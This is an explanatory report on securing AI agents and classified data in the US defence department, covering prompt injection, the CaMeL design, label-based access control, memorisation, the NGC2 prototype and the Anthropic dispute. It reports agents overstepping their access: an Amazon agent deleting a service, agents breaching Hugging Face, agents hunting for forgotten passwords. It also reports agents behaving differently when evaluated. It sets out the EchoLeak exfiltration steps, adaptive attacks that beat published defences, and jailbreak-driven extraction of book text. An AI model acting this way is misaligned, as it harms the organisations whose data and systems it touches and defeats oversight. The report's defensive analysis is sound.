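Programmers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let customers choose a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler overwrote it because its own permission covered the folder.

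A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates on all of a company's devices and can therefore write almost anywhere on them. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply the latest update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The enforcement point allows this because a trusted agent is using a permission it has. The resulting log looks legitimate, which delays detection.

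The compiler's designers could fix their program by having it write the customer's file with the customer's permission and the statistics with its own. The delegated credential does much the same for an agent. It works well when the person giving the order lacks permission for the action, as with the firewall logs.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent because the instructions come from someone who isn't a user. Lee is allowed to read report 318, and so is the agent when it acts for Lee. A conventional program treats the report as data, whatever words it contains. A language model receives Lee's request and the report as one sequence of text, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will follow only the instructions in the request.

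### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the employee's own email and files. The researchers called it EchoLeak. In general terms, the attack went as follows:

1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's material and retrieves the email along with other documents.
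3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the material in front of it and puts that information into a web address inside its answer.
4. The employee's software contacts the address automatically to display the answer, and the information goes with the request.

The employee never has to click on anything, or even open the email.

An enforcement point at each step would have allowed it. Outsiders are allowed to email employees. Copilot was acting for an employee who was allowed to read the email and the sensitive documents, and to see an answer based on them. The last request came from the employee's approved device and went through a Microsoft service that the rules already allowed. The data still left the company because no check connected the sensitive document in step 2 with the outside address in step 4.

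The researchers showed that EchoLeak could bypass Microsoft's defences aimed at content, including a filter for injected instructions. Microsoft then repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

GenAI.mil combines similar features. Its Gemini product retrieves documents and also draws on Google Search, which the War Department presents as a way to make answers more reliable. Search may well do that, but it also means that text written by anyone on the internet can reach a model that is handling restricted information. Whether an attack like EchoLeak would work on GenAI.mil depends on which outside addresses the system can contact and how its software displays answers.

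Even a rare success would add up at this scale. In April, staff were using agents about 180,000 times a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one session in 10,000 involves a planted instruction and that the model obeys 5% of them:

180,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.9 successful attacks a week, or about 47 a year

Better training could reduce the 5%, but an attacker who knows the defence can keep rewording the instruction until one version works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and got past most of them in the great majority of attempts, although the defences' designers had reported very low attack success rates.

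### Putting the rules outside the model

Another approach is to design the system so that a fooled model can do less harm. The best-known design, CaMeL, uses two language models with an ordinary program between them. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose Lee asks the agent to find the part number in report 318 and email it to the supply clerk. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

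1. The planning model reads Lee's request and a list of the available tools. It never reads the report. It writes a short program: open report 318, extract the part number, look up the clerk's address in the directory, send the number to that address.
2. An interpreter, a conventional piece of software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When it needs to extract the part number, it passes the report to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools. It can only fill in the blank that the program gives it.
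4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The part number carries the label of report 318.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with written rules. If a rule forbids the action, the interpreter stops or asks Lee.

The planted line about the inventory might still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send email, and the program has no step that opens the inventory. An attacker can't add such a step, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the report.

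The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which the agent follows the right steps with false data. If Lee had asked the agent to send the number to the address given in the report, the attacker could have put a false address there. The label would identify the address as coming from an untrusted document, and a rule could require Lee's approval before the agent used it.

When the program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read the value *x*. Then

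*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

and the interpreter allows an email only if the recipient is in that set. If Lee, the clerk and a contractor may read the report, but only Lee and the clerk may read the inventory, a message based on both can go to the clerk but not to the contractor. The same rule should stop an attack like EchoLeak, provided that the interpreter also controls the step in which the user's software contacts a web address. The owner of the outside address isn't among the people who may read the document.

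CaMeL extends zero trust by using its interpreter as a policy enforcement point that checks the flow of data through a whole task, whereas a conventional one checks a single request. The interpreter's rules are ordinary code, so an engineer can read them and prove properties of them, which nobody can do with a model's weights. The topics Booth and colleagues list for NIST's project include the same idea of tracking the provenance of prompts and data so that policy can depend on it.

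The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace accounts, with attacks hidden in the text that the agent has to read. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer of the tasks than an undefended agent and used considerably more computing. The extra computing is an obstacle for the Department. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, already says "We don't have the capacity" for all the AI that people want to run.

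The design doesn't work for some requests. If Lee says "do whatever the maintenance officer's email tells me to do", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules and tag the data, and the Department still has no common standard for its tags. If the rules are too strict, Lee will get so many approval requests that they cause the consent fatigue NIST describes.

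CaMeL also does not check whether information is true. If report 318 contains a false part number, the quarantined model extracts it and the clerk receives it. The contractor's false report about the oil-pressure warning would also get through, because a wrong answer to Lee breaks no rule about who may read what. Information can also leak indirectly. If the program contacts an outside website once for every truck that needs repair, the website's owner can count the trucks without seeing any records.

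*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) later extended the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. It had seemed a poor fit for these agents because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. In the extended version, the planning model writes out the whole procedure in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. This kept planted text from adding new steps, but an attacker who controlled what was on the screen could still steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. At best, the agent retained a little over half of the performance of leading agents.

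Official advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes parts of this idea. It recommends explicit limits on an agent's planning and separate components for planning, reading and acting. This is looser than CaMeL because an organisation could use models for all three roles and let them pass text freely to one another, including any planted instructions. CaMeL's stricter approach looks feasible for routine office work on GenAI.mil because an agent that drafts award submissions, for example, follows nearly the same steps every time, so a fixed plan would limit it little.

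### Intruders and agents already inside

Lieutenant General Stanton takes a simpler view of the danger. Speaking about the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, Stanton said that the same defences keep an AI system out whether or not it means harm. Stanton also indicated to Harper that the Department needs no separate defences against commercial models that go rogue.

This is largely right for an intruder. If a hostile state's agent and a company's runaway test agent exploit the same flaw in the login software, both get in, and microsegmentation slows both equally. It would be a mistake to spend money on special defenses against accidents while the ordinary defenses still have flaws.

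Intent does matter after a break-in, because a company whose agents broke in by accident can switch them off and hand over its records, while a hostile government will do neither. This is only a small objection to Stanton's point, which was about prevention.

The claim is incomplete because it concerns "gaining access", and the agents on GenAI.mil already have it. An authorised agent can do harm in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

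- **An outsider tricks it**, as in EchoLeak. The remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the planning and to check where data goes.
- **It misjudges a legitimate task.** Breaking Defense recounts a reported case in which an Amazon agent, Kiro, decided that the best way to upgrade a service was to delete it and start again, causing a 13-hour outage. Tracking untrusted text would not have helped, since there was no attacker. Backups would have, as would a rule that a person must approve deletions.
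- **Its own user misuses it**, like the employee who wanted the firewall logs gone. The remedy is a delegated credential that gives the agent no more access than the user has.

Least privilege reduces the damage in all three cases, which supports Stanton's broader argument for zero trust. Stanton also said the Department must be able to see what its own agents are doing and control them. An agent can also move from one of the two situations to the other. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may look for forgotten passwords or exploit a flaw to finish its task. Once it tries to enter a zone where it has no permission, it becomes an intruder, and the defences Stanton described apply to it again.

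A purple team could add a simple test of authorised agents to its zero trust assessments. The team could place a harmless instruction in a shared document, such as a line asking the reader to mention herons, and count how many agents do so in their reports. The document should look like normal work, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents behave differently during an evaluation. Administrators could then remove the email and ordering tools from every agent that followed the instruction, or give those agents a stricter design. Passing the test would be only weak evidence that an agent is secure, since a cleverer instruction might still succeed.

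## The Army's battlefield data prototype and access by need to know

A delegated credential limits an agent to what its user may see, but this is no protection if the user may see everything. In September 2025 an Army official warned that a prototype of the Army's new battlefield network had this fault. The Army says it has fixed most of the problems he found. Its longer-term remedy is to label data and compare each label with the user's clearance and task. This work is slow, and machine learning makes it harder because a model trained on many labelled records mixes them in its weights.

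### Everyone could see everything

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to bring information from many separate military systems onto one screen. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: radios and satellites that carry the data, servers and cloud services that store it, a common data layer that shares it, and applications that show it to soldiers. Machine learning services also draw on the data layer. Sharing data this way makes access control more important, because an intruder who would have found mostly supply records in an old supply system might find data of any kind in the common layer.

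In 2025, Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype. Its partners included Microsoft and the data analytics company Palantir. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo about its security. Breaking Defense published the story on 1 October. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, quotes Chiulli as writing that "we cannot control who sees what". The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log this access.

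Some third-party applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, though many of these may have been harmless. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk", given how likely it was that an adversary could get in and stay undetected.

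The prototype neither limited users to the access their jobs require nor logged all traffic, breaking two of the three rules Kindervag had drawn up 15 years earlier. Chiulli wrote that the cause seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

### The replies and the later tests

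Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement could be true without contradicting Chiulli, who was also writing about other companies' applications and the system as a whole.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said many of the issues had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought just one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

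This is believable for flaws in code, and engineers can also switch on logging quickly. Deciding who should see what takes longer because somebody has to work it out for every kind of user and record. That autumn, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described access based on attributes as a goal. "We really want to achieve that," he said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

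Most of the later test results are about whether NGC2 works. In a test in late 2025, the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). Army evaluators who watched another test in January and February 2026 found progress in all four layers. GAO reports that they left a review of the system's vulnerabilities and tests of the data layer with poor cloud connections to future events. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, had not yet reported on the program in detail. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on more than 20 Army programs, but none on NGC2.

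The best evidence of better security comes from a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, which involved about 10,000 soldiers. By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

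If these accounts are right, the Army has made progress on two of Chiulli's three complaints, since it now checks the software and can see at least some of what happens on the network. But the accounts come from the officials who run the program, and they don't show whether soldiers can still open records they have no reason to see.

The Army is expanding the system anyway. In June 2026 it chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin, which had built a competing version, to lead the common data layer. Palantir remained a partner, and Raft was to supply the data registries and conversion tools, the U.S. Army announced. In October Anduril won a five-year Army contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, starting with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps in the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and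 four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule or full cost estimate.

In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, one leader defends the pace by saying that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". A slow network can get soldiers killed, but it is much easier to build access rules into a data layer while two divisions use it than to add them once 15 large formations depend on it.

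### Labels, attributes and need to know

In the Department, a clearance shows how far the government trusts a person with secrets. To read a particular secret at that level, the person must also need it for their current job, a requirement called need to know. For especially sensitive subjects, officials create compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see the information. A compartment might contain everything that comes from one informant.

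Attribute-based access control turns these ideas into a rule that a machine can apply. The policy decision point compares facts about the user with facts about the record:

allow if level(user) ≥ level(record)
and compartments(record) ⊆ compartments(user)
and the record's subject fits the user's task

The symbol ⊆ means that every compartment on the record is also on the user's list. Administrators don't have to write a separate permission for each person and file. When a sergeant moves from supply to intelligence, administrators change the sergeant's attributes, and the same rule then grants different access.

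The U.S. Department of Defense recommends building detailed data attributes into access checks in this way, as part of the data pillar. But the rule is useless for a record without a label, and labelling existing data is slow for several reasons:

- One document may contain paragraphs at different levels. A stream of drone video has no paragraphs at all, and its sensitivity can change when the camera turns.
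- The decision to classify something new belongs to specially designated officials, so a programmer can't simply guess.
- Applications convert data as they pass it on. If one of them turns an informant's report into a red symbol on a map and drops the label, everyone with the map can see what the informant reported.
- Need to know changes during a battle. A report on a bridge may matter to one battalion today and to another tomorrow. The label should therefore describe the report, and a separate rule should connect it to whoever is near the bridge.

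The Department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Reading them at a page a minute would take one person nearly 1,200 years of full-time work.

On 5 October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI for this job. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), a small deployment should begin within six months. It will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Department's original classification decisions.

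There is a good case for trying automated labeling. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials using outdated tools, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. Over-classification also does harm, for example when it keeps an ambush warning from an allied unit on the same road. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mistakes, and that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a wrong label to be a disaster.

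Wallin also warned that AI could make mistakes faster. Human officials may well make more mistakes, but theirs differ from one official to the next, whereas a single model may make the same mistake on every document about a particular radar. An adversary who obtained a few of those documents could guess that there were more. Random checks across all subjects might miss this kind of error, so reviewers should also sample each subject separately.

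### What a model's label should be

Suppose the labels are perfect and an intelligence unit wants a model that can answer questions about a bridge. The unit has four records, each in a different compartment. All names are invented.

| Record | Level | Compartment | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret | RIVER | Drone pictures showing that the bridge can carry tanks |
| 2 | Secret | STONE | An intercepted radio call about fuel trucks crossing at night |
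| 3 | Top secret | LANTERN | An informant's report naming the unit that guards the bridge |
| 4 | Secret | ORCHARD | A plan to attack the bridge on Friday |

If the unit trains a model on all four, any answer may depend on any of the records. The safe label for the model therefore combines all the labels in its training data. It takes the highest level and every compartment. Mathematicians call this combination the least upper bound, because it is the lowest label that is at least as strict as each of the originals. Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In symbols, for training records *d*₁ to *dₙ*,

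label(model) ≥ label(*d*₁) ⊔ label(*d*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*dₙ*)

where ⊔ means "combined with". For the bridge, the result is top secret with RIVER, STONE, LANTERN and ORCHARD. An analyst with a secret clearance and access to RIVER and STONE may read half of the training data but can't use the model at all.

The rule includes "at least" because facts can be more sensitive together than apart, a concern Wallin also raised about declassification. An official might therefore give the model a stricter label than any formula would produce.

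Combining labels quickly excludes most people. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 staff and each compartment admits half of them, independently of the others. About 63 people could see data labeled with four compartments, and about one could see data labeled with ten. Real lists overlap more than this because senior staff tend to be on many of them, but the people who most need quick answers are usually not senior.

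Retrieval avoids much of the problem. The unit can use a general model that has never seen the four records and keep them in a store with their labels. When the analyst asks about the bridge, the system does the following:

1. It looks up the analyst's attributes and removes every record that the analyst may not read.
2. It searches what is left, finds records 1 and 2, and gives them to the model.
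3. The model answers from those two records.
4. The system labels the answer secret, RIVER and STONE, by applying the same rule to the records it used.

A planner with access to everything could ask the same question and get an answer based on all four records. If the analyst lost access to STONE overnight, the next morning's search would leave out record 2. If the analyst were instead using a model trained on the records, the owner would have to withdraw the whole model from the analyst.

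The order of the steps matters because if the system searched first and then told the model not to mention anything from LANTERN, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction, and an attacker could use prompt injection against it. The system must also keep each user's conversations separate. If the analyst continued a chat that the planner had begun, the planner's records would still be in the model's context.

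Some tasks still require training. A model needs thousands of pictures to learn to recognise a camouflaged launcher, so retrieving three documents when a user asks a question isn't enough. The unit could train such a model on pictures from a single compartment, which keeps the model's label simple. Retrieval is usually better for written reports, because most questions about them concern particular facts.

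### How much a model gives away

The combination rule is justified only if models keep more than general lessons from their training data, and experiments show that they can. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The chance of extracting a passage rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the quotation used as a prompt.

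Some later models can reproduce most of a book. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, with no attempt to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced up to 95.8% after a jailbreak, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4%.

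The companies have since replaced all four models. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the internet is full of copies and quotations. A model is much less likely to reproduce a patrol report that appears only once in its training data. But military staff copy important reports into summaries, briefings and other reports, so the most important facts may also appear most often in the training data.

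Engineers can reduce memorisation with differential privacy. During training, they cap each record's influence on the weights and add random noise. This guarantees that no single record changes the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, where the engineers choose ε. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, which is strong protection. The protection weakens when several records contain the same fact. For ten reports about one informant, the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which offers almost no protection. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

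Differential privacy could therefore justify more confidence in a model trained on many unrelated records, such as soldiers' medical files, but it is a poor reason to relax the label on a model trained on intelligence reports, which tend to cover the same few subjects.

### Separate weights for separate compartments

Researchers have tried to combine the benefits of training with the control of retrieval by keeping each compartment's lessons in separate weights. The usual tool is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the main model unchanged. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

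*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the adapter has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

The intelligence unit could train one adapter for each compartment. When the analyst logged in, the server would load the adapters for RIVER and STONE and leave the others on disk. An enforcement point can do this reliably, since unloaded weights can't reveal anything. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. Another advantage is that only one adapter needs retraining if the owner must withdraw a record.

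Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) built similar models in *Permissioned LLMs* and proposed a way to test them. A tester compares how well the model handles a compartment's material for users with and without access. A small difference means that either the separation has failed or the adapter adds nothing useful.

This approach is weak on questions that cross compartments. The RIVER adapter has learned about the bridge and the STONE adapter about the fuel trucks, but neither has learned that the trucks use the bridge. Two adapters that work well alone can also interfere with each other when the server adds them together. The unit could instead train an adapter for every combination of compartments. Four compartments would need 15 adapters (2⁴ − 1), which is manageable, but ten would need 1,023.

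A different approach, tried in *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps everything in one set of weights and trains the model to withhold restricted knowledge unless the prompt contains a secret key. This is convenient and works much like a backdoor used for a good purpose. But a thief who copied the weights would have all the restricted knowledge, and further training might remove the restriction. Under the combination rule, such a model should have the strictest label of all its data, however well it withholds restricted knowledge in tests.

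### Plans to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Department planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models could process such data but were not trained on it. A model can use a secret report to answer a question without retaining it, but training on the report stores its information in the weights used to answer every later user.

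The training would use a copy of a company's model in a data centre approved for classified work. The Department would still own the data. Company staff with security clearances might see the data in rare cases, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Department intended to try the method on unclassified data first. It did not comment on the plans at the time.

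The plan has a reasonable military rationale. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such models could give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that commercial models were running on both classified and unclassified systems by September. But as of early December, the Department had not publicly confirmed any training on classified data.

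An approved data centre protects the data during training, but it doesn't determine who may use the finished model. If the Department trained one model on surveillance reports from many compartments, the combination rule would restrict it to very few people. Giving everyone with a top secret clearance access to it would in effect remove the compartments' protection from whatever the model had memorised.

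The trial with unclassified data could help the Department decide. Engineers could add a few hundred invented reports to the training data, each with a made-up code word, including some reports once and others ten or a hundred times. They would then try to extract the code words from the finished model. This would let the Department measure for itself how many copies of a report are needed before the model repeats it. Failing to extract any code words would be only partly reassuring, because anyone who had kept the weights could use a better extraction method if one appeared later.

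### Deciding without a connection

All these checks require a soldier's device to reach the policy decision point, which it often can't do on a battlefield. Soldiers in the July exercise temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, Axios reported. Some antennas overheated, and soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). I Corps will have a harder time staying connected, since its units may be thousands of miles apart and an enemy would try to jam their signals.

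A cut-off device could refuse every request, which is secure but may leave soldiers without a map. It could allow every request, but then an enemy could defeat the access rules simply by jamming a radio. A better design puts a small policy decision point in the unit's own vehicles:

1. Before the unit leaves, its server downloads a signed copy of the rules and of each soldier's attributes, with an expiry time.
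2. While the connection lasts, the server updates its copy every few minutes.
3. When the connection fails, the server decides from the last copy it received and stores a log of its decisions.
4. When the copy expires, the server refuses sensitive records but still shows basic information, such as a map.
5. When the connection returns, the server sends its log to headquarters and collects the new rules.

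Choosing the expiry time is difficult because headquarters can't withdraw access from a device it can't reach. If permissions last 72 hours and the enemy captures a tablet one hour after its last update, the tablet's permissions remain valid for another 71 hours. A 12-hour limit would leave the enemy at most 11 hours, but a friendly unit cut off for two days would lose its access when it most needed help. The Army could set different limits for different data. The positions of friendly troops might stay available for a day, since they soon go out of date, and informants' reports for only an hour or two.

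In 2020 Army Chief Warrant Officer Benjamin Koontz added zero trust controls to servers that tactical units already had, then organised four events in which red teams tried to break in and extract data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Cites Data, Culture for Zero Trust Success*. This suggests that units don't have to wait for new hardware. It is less clear how such controls would perform in a jammed network with thousands of users, and the Army's evaluators said they still had to test similar conditions.

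### What a captured tablet gives away

An earlier version of the NGC2 software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once and other security controls work in the background. The change was sensible, because people who can't type a password will find a way around it. The drawback is that a tablet captured soon after a login may still be unlocked, and encryption protects its data only while it is locked. One remedy would be a small radio tag on the soldier's uniform that locks the tablet when the two are more than a few metres apart.

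Headquarters could also send a command to erase the tablet, but the command won't arrive if the captor has wrapped it in metal foil. The Army should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually read whatever is on the tablet. The combination rule applies to the tablet as well as to models, so the tablet is as sensitive as everything on it taken together, including the positions of friendly forces that NGC2 shows in real time.

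A model stored on the tablet makes this worse. On a network, an enforcement point can limit and record questions. An enemy who captures a tablet can ask millions of questions without anyone noticing, or copy the weights and study them for years. If the Army had trained the model on all four bridge records, the enemy might learn about the informant from a tablet whose owner had never heard of LANTERN. With a general model and a retrieval store, the enemy would get only the records the unit had loaded for that mission. This is a strong reason to use retrieval at the front, even if a trained model would give slightly better answers.

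### Letting a commander take the risk

A rigid rule can also lead to deaths. Suppose an allied battalion is about to cross the bridge and the pictures in RIVER show mines on it, but the allies aren't on the list. Under Stanton's plan for the secret network, as Harper reports it, the corps commander could decide to share the pictures anyway, as long as the risk stays within "that commander's purview". Enforcement points at the unit's boundaries would keep the risk there, and the security appliance would check whatever went back to the wider network.

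This is a good division of responsibility, because the commander knows how urgent the crossing is and the defender of the secret network knows what a bad file could do to everyone else. It works better against bad data coming in than against secrets going out, because a disclosure can't be undone once the allies have seen the pictures. If an enemy has broken into the allies' network, the damage may spread beyond the corps to every unit that relies on the same drones.

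Models are also harder to check at the border than documents. Suppose the corps trains a model to spot launchers, using thousands of allied pictures that nobody has checked, and then offers the model to the rest of the Army. The appliance can't tell from the weights which pictures the model learned from, or whether any were poisoned. The corps could instead send the pictures through the appliance, with their labels and provenance, and let the wider network train a new model on those that pass. That would take longer, but the commander's decision to trust the pictures would still apply only within the corps.

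## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and trust in a model's supplier

A buyer who checks the signature on a model still has to trust the company that signed it. In March 2026 the Department declared Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. A federal court in California ruled against the Department in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for it in September, under a different law. The California judge dealt mainly with the copies of Claude that the Department already had, which Anthropic could not change. The appeals court considered future versions, which Anthropic would train. Both courts described the technology accurately, but the appeals court's description applies to every company that trains a model, including those the Department chose instead.

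### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

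The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

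The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Department call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's answer. Anthropic denied wanting any part in military decisions, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought a role in operations beyond the usage policy.

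In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

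Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### Two designations and two rulings

The formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. No American company had received the designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Department's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

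Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Department had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Section 3252 of the military code covers national security systems, and a district court can review decisions made under it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology across the government, and challenges to exclusions under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

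On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation under section 3252 was arbitrary and did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Some of the strongest evidence came from the government's own conduct. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The court stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

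On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
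| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition. The conflict over free speech is harder to explain by differences in wording, because the two courts gave different accounts of why the same officials acted in the same week.

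On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

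### The argument the majority accepted

The majority's security argument does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. It has five steps:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, as the company itself acknowledges.
2. Such restrictions have stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
3. Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
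4. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad left the Department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.
5. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic's ability to shape Claude is therefore a risk under the act, whatever its intentions.

On the last step, the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as Bot Mutiny quotes it.

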